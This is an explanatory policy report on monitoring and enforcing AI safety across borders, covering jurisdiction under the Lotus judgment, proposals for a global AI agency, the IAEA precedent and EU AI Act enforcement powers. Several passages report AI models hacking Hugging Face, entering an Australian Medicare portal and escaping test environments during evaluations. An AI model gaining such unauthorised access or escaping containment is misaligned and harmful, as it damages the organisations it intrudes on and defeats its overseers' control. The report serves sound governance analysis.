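# Regional and Peer Arrangements for Monitoring and Enforcing AI Safety Across Borders

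## What it takes to oversee AI across borders

Cross-border oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring AI developers and enforcing safety rules when the developer works under one government and the people at risk live under another. Monitoring is finding out what developers are doing, through reports, tests, inspections or technical measurement. Enforcement is making a developer or a state comply, or penalizing it for not complying. Inside its own borders, a government can do both by passing a law and paying people to apply it, but across a border it depends heavily on what the other state or the company will allow.

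Overseeing AI across borders is hardest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that developers build most of these models in the United States and China, while the risks are global.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 lend that observation some support. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during an evaluation, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into files on a statistics portal of Medicare,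 Australia's public health insurance programme. The Australian government made this public in September, and Cyprus Mail reported it in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The Australian case shows the cross-border problem most clearly, because the developer was American and the victim was a foreign government. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the intrusion to 18 June and quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling its impact "relatively minor". The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Australia's own systems missed the intrusion. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI spotted it in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing a public-facing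 disclosures mailbox. Australia therefore depended on a foreign company to report its own conduct, and the company chose when to do so.

### Sovereignty and the three kinds of jurisdiction

The legal obstacle is sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its own territory, which implies that no other state holds authority there. Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules, and adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of courts to judge cases under them. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to impose the outcome by coercion, such as searching an office, seizing money or arresting someone. A state can extend its rules and court cases across a border fairly easily, but it can't use coercion on the other side.

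The standard authority for this is the Lotus judgment, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave in 1927. A French steamer, the Lotus, and a Turkish one, the Boz-Kourt, had collided on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. Turkey arrested Lieutenant Demons, an officer of the French ship, and prosecuted him and the Turkish captain for involuntary manslaughter. France objected that Turkey needed a basis in international law to try a foreigner for something he had done aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him as long as no rule of international law prohibited it.

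The Court sided with Turkey. According to the text of the judgment published by WorldCourts, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule drawn from custom or a treaty allows it. But the Court held that this does not stop a state from applying its own laws in its own courts to things people have done abroad, where international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion".

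Turkey could use that discretion only because it had Demons in custody. According to France, the Turkish court claimed jurisdiction under a penal code article on foreigners who commit offences abroad against Turkey or a Turkish subject, and that article applied only if they were arrested in Turkey.

The judges also treated the collision as an event on both ships. Its effects fell on the Turkish vessel, which counted as Turkish territory, and they knew of no rule that forbade Turkey to take this into account. An intrusion that starts on American computers and ends on an Australian server is a similar case. The judgment's ban on coercion in another state's territory still stands, but this more permissive part has weakened. Later treaties reserved criminal cases over collisions on the high seas to the ship's own state and the accused's, and many lawyers now expect a state to show a real link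 to whatever it regulates abroad.

Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, and after the Medicare incident a government task force is examining whether anyone broke that law and whether it is fit for such cases, ITPro reported. An Australian court might one day hear the matter. But Australian police cannot enter an office in San Francisco and copy its logs unless the American government or the company agrees. Australia does have leverage over what OpenAI keeps in the country, such as customers, contracts and perhaps money. The European Union uses the same kind of leverage, and its inquiries into the summer's incidents, which Bloomberg expected in December to turn into formal proceedings, will test how effective it is.

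### A ladder of delegation

The other way past the obstacle is consent, and a treaty is one form of consent that the Lotus judges named. States can agree in advance to let one another, or a common body, act on their soil in ways that would otherwise be forbidden. Granting authority to a common body is called delegation, but states can also give up some of their freedom of action without creating such a body. The ladder below runs from the lightest commitment to the heaviest, using an apartment building with several owners as an everyday comparison.

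| Rung | What the states agree to do | What each state gives up | In the apartment building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Talk to one another before acting | The freedom to act without warning | An owner tells the neighbours before knocking down a wall |
| Information sharing | Pass on test results, incident reports and similar records | Some secrecy | The owners show one another their electrical certificates |
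| Peer review | Let other members assess their record and report on it | The last word on how well they are doing | Two owners look over a third's building work and pin their opinion to the noticeboard |
| Inspection | Admit outside officials to sites, staff and files | Sole control over who comes in and looks | An electrician of the owners' association comes in and opens the fuse box |
| Binding decision | Obey a common ruling, even one they opposed | The right to refuse | A majority vote obliges every owner to help pay for a new roof |
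| Sanction | Accept a penalty for a breach | Immunity from punishment | The association fines an owner who will not pay |

Arrangements up to and including peer review don't transfer any coercive power. A scathing review may embarrass a government, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Lotus rule starts to matter with inspection, because foreign officials are then working on national territory and need permission to be there.

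Real institutions can reach a high level of oversight without the capacities below it. A body may have the right to impose fines but hardly any inspectors, or the reverse. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act, according to Bloomberg, which puts it at the highest level whatever its capacity to inspect. AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, usually can inspect but not fine. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined has the power to act on what it finds.

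A state can also hand over only powers that it has. Schwab and colleagues' working paper maps the rules of nineteen countries and the EU on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of these matters, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. If states like these pooled their existing powers in a common body, it would have little authority. The states would first have to legislate, or write the new powers into the treaty itself, as far as their constitutions allow.

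### Where the developers and the computers are

Overseeing AI across borders depends most on the consent of the countries where developers and their computing power are located. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries combined have less than a fifth.

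Large data centres follow the same pattern. Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware, and the five largest, all American, make up 4.4 gigawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest, at 1,246 megawatts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The ranking is not about to change much, because the five largest sites by planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), due for completion in 2027 and 2028, are also American.

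These are outside estimates that Epoch builds from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and reports that the database covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September. Smuggling makes China's share even harder to determine, since Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equals about a third of the country's total. These uncertainties are still far too small to close a gap of seven to one. The national shares also rest on customs and production records rather than on the list of sites, so two fairly separate methods support the same conclusion.

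AI computing power is spread across more countries than the companies that own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so a data centre that one of them runs abroad is subject to two governments. The host country can send officials into the building, and the home state, where the company is established and does its main work, can act against its headquarters and directors.

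Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from the whole of Europe. "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", since it admits models of historical interest or with many citations. Schwab and colleagues use a stricter test from a Californian law, which sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. By that measure, none of their twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU and Canada, hosts a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power is below the threshold.

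For these reasons, a geographic region is an awkward unit for overseeing AI. Regional organisations tend to work on things that neighbours share, such as a river, a fishery or a land border. But an AI risk can originate far from the people exposed to it, as it did across the Pacific in the Medicare incident. A European or African body would have few if any frontier developers among its members' companies. A region wide enough to include the United States or China would consist of one dominant country and its neighbours.

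Geography still matters for some purposes because chips are physical goods that cross borders. Malaysia, where Epoch AI tracks large data centres in the state of Johor, lies on one of the routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Customs services could notice such a gap by comparing their records, which requires only the second rung of the ladder.

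### Overseeing development and overseeing use

Oversight can also cover different stages of a model's life, from development, when a company trains, tests and secures it, to its later use by people and firms. Schwab and colleagues place risk assessment and evaluation at the development stage and prohibitions and incident reporting at the use stage, and they argue that duties at one stage cannot simply replace duties at the other. Their example is sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but the images may appear wherever people can access the model. A country without a developer can prosecute the person who made the images, but it has no say over the training.

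Most existing rules govern how AI systems are used. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks countries without frontier developers should still focus on rules about use, because the United States will not let outsiders bind its companies' development work. He may be right about the politics, but such rules would not have covered the three incidents of 2026, which all happened while developers were testing their models, with no customer involved. For example, no rule about how Australians may use OpenAI's products would have applied to the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

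### Four answers to who should oversee

Advocates of a global regulator want states to give one body, open to all of them, the authority to set and supervise safety rules, because a dangerous model could come from any country and do harm in any other. Others prefer regional bodies with binding powers, as in Europe, because a smaller group of states with similar laws can agree on inspections and fines long before the whole world does. Supporters of peer arrangements want national authorities to keep their powers, share information, review one another's work and accept one another's tests, with no body above them. A fourth group would leave enforcement to the state where a developer is headquartered, because only that state can compel the developer there without another government's permission.

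## The case for a single global regulator

Advocates of a global regulator start from the fact that AI risks cross borders. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this as his reason for joining a call for international control of frontier models in September 2026, writing that "effective safeguards will require international cooperation," according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

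Advocates add that cooperation among some states isn't enough, because one country with weak rules can undo the work of the rest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are guesses about gaps that change with every new model. The argument is also much weaker for ordinary harms, where every country that regulates does some good, than for catastrophes that a single model from one holdout could cause.

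With several authorities, a government or company can also pick the most lenient one, which scholars call forum shopping. Each authority needs its own testers, but few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. A single regulator could test a model once on everyone's behalf. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects developers to want common procedures, because they would otherwise have to supply the same information in a dozen slightly different forms and wait through repeated tests.

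### What older institutions suggest

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, checked such arguments against the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies. They argue that two considerations favour a single global institution for AI, two count against it, and two depend on how states design the institution.

One argument for a single global regulator is the political power it could have. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost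 three decades to correct the problem.

A single body would also be more efficient. With hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements, states pay several times over for travel, reporting and staff, and poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to keep up. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues already saw the same problem with AI meetings.

On the other side, central institutions are slow to set up and vulnerable afterwards. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of adding parties, since the later negotiators also dealt with services and intellectual property and founded the WTO. But talks also tend to drag when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know more than governments, and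 both are true of AI. Once a central body exists, lobbyists have a single target, and if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Strict rules also put states off joining.

Forum shopping is one of the two considerations that depend on design. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. But campaigners frustrated with stalled arms talks also changed forum, which led to the treaty banning landmines. The United States has backed most successful moves. In the case of AI, Canada and France proposed an international panel in 2018, the United States vetoed it at the G7, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A global regulator can't stop a state from forum shopping if that state is powerful enough to stay out.

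The last consideration, policy coordination, could also favour either a central body or separate ones. Separate bodies sometimes converge without a plan, as a patchwork of trade agreements did before it became the WTO, though that took decades. Cihon and colleagues therefore advised watching the existing AI bodies for conflict, for coordination and for whether they filled gaps, before deciding on a central one. They feared that a badly designed institution would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Six years later, at least one large gap remains, because of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues covered, only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

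### Who wants a global body now

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Singapore joined on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The call carries 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. The countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

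The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

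On the ladder of delegation, these powers would reach inspection at most, and the signatories mention neither binding decisions nor sanctions. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so the signatories are mostly not the governments that would have to open their data centres for verification.

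About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower, more concrete request on 13 October in a letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register, eventually public, of significant security incidents. They also want frontier models to have no connection to outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. They consider voluntary commitments inadequate. Six American companies had made such commitments in a White House accord a month earlier. The scientists' proposal responds directly to incidents that summer in which models escaped from their test environments.

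Not everyone in Brussels thinks a new body is urgent. On 9 October, less than three weeks after von der Leyen signed the Nordic call, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

A UN role also has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese researchers wrote with some foreign contributors, argues for a framework centred on the United Nations, on the grounds that national and regional rules struggle to constrain AI. The Chinese government has separately proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

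Governments have so far asked for less than many experts have. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported. A year later, the 22 leaders proposed exploring an institution.

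### Two designs for a global body

Belfield and the MIRI researchers describe the membership and powers of such a body in much more detail. Belfield's International AI Agency would have three tasks, copied from the IAEA. It would develop safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help more countries share in the technology's benefits.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply. Belfield thinks this would hurt, because chips go out of date too quickly for a state to rely on a stockpile for long. Few companies would have to cooperate, since many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each item of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and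 59 manufacturers. He concedes that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to build frontier models with less computing power or to spread training across many sites.

MIRI's draft agreement would stop most frontier development, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the proposed limit.

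Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a developer could stay within the limit and still produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today.

| | Belfield's International AI Agency | MIRI's draft agreement |
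|---|---|---|
| Membership | More likely the United States and its allies, without China | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China |
| Inspection rights | Remote checks first, with visits to the largest data centres as a long-term aim | Continuing physical access to chips in monitored facilities, as well as interviews with researchers |
| Decision rule | No voting rule; the agency helps monitor compliance, and member states control the exports | An Executive Council governs, with the United States and China as its first members |
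| Sanction | Loss of access to the most advanced chips | Export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project |

Neither design is quite the global regulator that the original argument calls for. Belfield leaves China out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and fears that China would use inspections to spy. His sanction would make it harder to bring China in later, because it extends the chip controls that China opposes. The World Internet Conference study argues that such controls make other countries less able and less willing to take part in AI governance.

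MIRI's agreement includes China, but it puts two governments in charge of everyone else. A council of two can decide only if both agree, so each could presumably block a decision against itself. MIRI's researchers defend the arrangement by saying it reflects who holds power over AI. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and suggest that states begin with confidence-building and transparency.

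### The IAEA's route to sanctions, and North Korea

Støre and Belfield both take the IAEA as their model. The agency's inspectors compare the nuclear material that a state has declared with what they measure. If they find a discrepancy that the state can't explain, they report it to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement and, if so, calls on it to remedy the breach.

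The Board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but its main recourse is to report the breach to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Sanctions require nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

Detection worked in North Korea. Soon after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency began work there in 1992, their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency asked for access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. The agency's Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and in May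 the Council only called on North Korea to comply.

A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium programme for about eight years and then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect. The Board reported the case again in February, and the Council again did nothing of substance. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb and more than thirteen years after the Board's first report.

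An AI agency with the same route to sanctions would have a worse problem. North Korea had to rely on an ally on the Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto, so sanctions over a finding against an American or Chinese developer would probably be blocked there.

Belfield's chip embargo bypasses the Council, but it is a weak threat against the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory cut off American buyers, but all four rely on the United States for their security. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would have to police each other, with sanctions or outright disruption as the last resort. Neither design has a dependable penalty for the United States, which has most of the computing power.

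### Broad membership and shallow rules

The main objection to a global regulator is that a rule that more states must accept will demand less of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument in 1996. They argued that states mostly obey their treaties because they sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, and not, as other scholars had concluded, because treaties need little enforcement. The further a treaty moves states from what they would otherwise do, the more a state gains by cheating, and the heavier the penalty has to be. Nearly every country could therefore join an AI treaty and keep to it without making anyone safer.

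Cihon and colleagues apply the point to membership and conclude that a central AI body will probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth". Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Negotiators limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States left anyway. The September declaration fits the pattern, since leaders from five continents signed it but it contains no commitments.

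The IAEA has 178 members, by Belfield's count, and its inspections are intrusive, but the NPT requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they agree to offer. Most of the other members had no weapons programme, so they gave up little by accepting inspections. An AI body on the same terms would fail in its purpose because it would inspect everyone except the United States and China.

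Supporters of a global body reply that it could start with narrow powers and expand them, as the IAEA did. The agency was founded in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. The trade and ozone treaties also gained members and became stricter over time. But this process takes years, and Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch raised that objection to the September declaration. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that companies will carry on as before during the negotiations, while the EU and the United States could already prosecute them under existing laws, including those against computer intrusion.

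A global regulator that starts out weak can also stay that way. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective institution may block better ones, and suggest expiry dates for its rules or regular renegotiation to guard against this.

A body can start with few members or with few subjects. Starting with few members, as Belfield expects, makes strict rules easier to agree on, but countries outside could still undo the members' work, which is the problem a global body is meant to solve. The scientists' October proposal keeps membership open and limits the subject to containment and incident reports. Most countries could accept that easily because they have no frontier developers to contain. It would be harder for the United States and China to accept, but a register of incidents is much less to ask of them than inspectors in their data centres.

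## The case for a regional regulator with binding powers

Supporters of regional regulators cite the European Union as evidence that similar states can adopt strict rules without waiting for the United States and China. The EU's 27 members already share a market and a court whose rulings bind them, so they needed only one more law, the AI Act, to give a common authority power over AI developers. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products.

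The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission didn't need a treaty with any developer's home state to make these requests.

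The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine anyone under the Act. EU members had also spent decades building the courts and other institutions that the Act relies on, and a group of states without them would have to build them first.

### The Brussels effect

A large market can also change how foreign companies behave. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argues that EU rules often spread because companies find it easiest to follow them everywhere. Other governments sometimes copy the rules afterwards, partly because their own exporters already comply.

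Bradford sets five conditions for companies to apply EU rules worldwide:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them can usually sell anywhere.
- The people or things that the rules protect can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
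- Companies find it cheaper or easier to keep one standard worldwide than to make a separate version for Europe.

AI fits the conditions on size and mobility well. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and a developer can't escape the Act by moving its headquarters. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that foreign companies must comply if they want access to the EU market.

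Critics mostly doubt the last condition. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, so a safer training process adopted for Europe would probably benefit users everywhere. But the developer can vary filters, features and terms of use by country. In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread, especially through large American technology companies. That same year, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted a more limited effect, because companies adapt many AI systems to local customers anyway.

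Companies have separated their European business before. In 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, Facebook moved to take about 1.5 billion users outside Europe off its Irish terms of service, under which the law would have covered them. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU an AI model that could process images, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. But keeping a model off the European market doesn't protect European computers from an agent that escapes from a test in California.

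Companies' response to the code of practice is some evidence of the EU's market power. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. The code's effect on the signatories is hard to judge because they had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. Other governments have been slower to follow, and none of the nineteen countries that Schwab and colleagues reviewed has copied the EU's binding duty to evaluate models.

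The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". This is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, unless the developer can show that it is an exception. The threshold is a tenth of California's. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose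 AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model that the developer has not reported, or one below the threshold with comparable abilities or impact.

Notification can therefore come before a model is on sale, but the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* treats this exclusion as a limit on the whole law. However, the duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks that stem from a model's development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. This guidance isn't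 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Whether the Act covers models before release matters for the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern models that escaped during testing.

### What developers must do

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document the results. They must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. And they must protect both the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

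The code of practice spells out these duties. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories promise to send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and to keep a model off the market if they judge its risks unacceptable. The code also sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm. A comparable rule in Australia, if it covered models in testing, would have given OpenAI much less choice about when to report the Medicare intrusion.

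A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a model on the EU market. The representative is a person or firm that the AI Office can contact for documents and answers. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules. The appointment gives the Commission someone to deal with in the EU, but the representative doesn't hold the model and can't hand it over if the developer refuses.

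### From an alert to a recall

The Act gives most decisions to the Commission, and a developer's right to object varies from step to step.

| Step | Who decides | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The Commission | It can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception. If the Commission designated the model, the developer can ask for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
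| Risk and incident duties | The developer chooses its methods and the Commission judges them | It can use methods outside the code of practice if it shows that they are adequate |
| Authorised representative | The developer chooses | It can choose whom to appoint, but it can't enter the market without one |
| Alert about a model | A majority of the Scientific Panel | The Act provides no right of reply at this stage |
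| Request for information | The Commission | It can ask for more time |
| Evaluation | The AI Office, after consulting the member states | It can object to an outside expert who isn't independent |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission | It can offer commitments of its own |
| Fine | The Commission | It can answer the preliminary findings and then go to court |

The European Commission appoints the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. It called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control. *Article 90* of the Act lets the panel warn the AI Office about a specific risk or about a model that should be classed as posing systemic risk. A formal alert needs a majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 experts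 must agree when all 60 seats are filled. After an alert, the Commission can decide whether to use its powers. The AI Office can also learn of problems from whistleblowers and from companies that build on a model, which can file complaints through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have outside experts do so if the answers are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative.

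For these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, allows it to ask for source code, access to the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). The Commission can ask for any access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators are testing. On paper, the EU therefore has inspection rights that Belfield's proposed global agency would take years to get. But if an American developer refuses, the Commission can only fine it and try to keep its model off the European market.

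The Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its basic obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The text sets no such condition for a recall, though a recall is more drastic. A recall can't retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

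The AI Office can talk with a developer before requesting information, access or measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases without a finding that they broke the law. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, criticised Europe's "silence" after the summer's first autonomous intrusion.

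The procedural rules let the Commission block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This could be the Commission's most useful power against a dangerous new model, but a court may strike it down if it is challenged. The Act's provision on fines doesn't mention these emergency measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers didn't grant.

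### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives missing or misleading information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets one ceiling for all four, although Christoph gives a lower one for withholding information or access. If T is the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the ceiling is

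maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The examples below use assumed turnovers.

| | Assumed worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| Small developer | €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |

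For most other breaches of the Act, the ceiling on a small firm's fine is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such exception. Its ceiling is therefore much higher relative to a small developer's size, though the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

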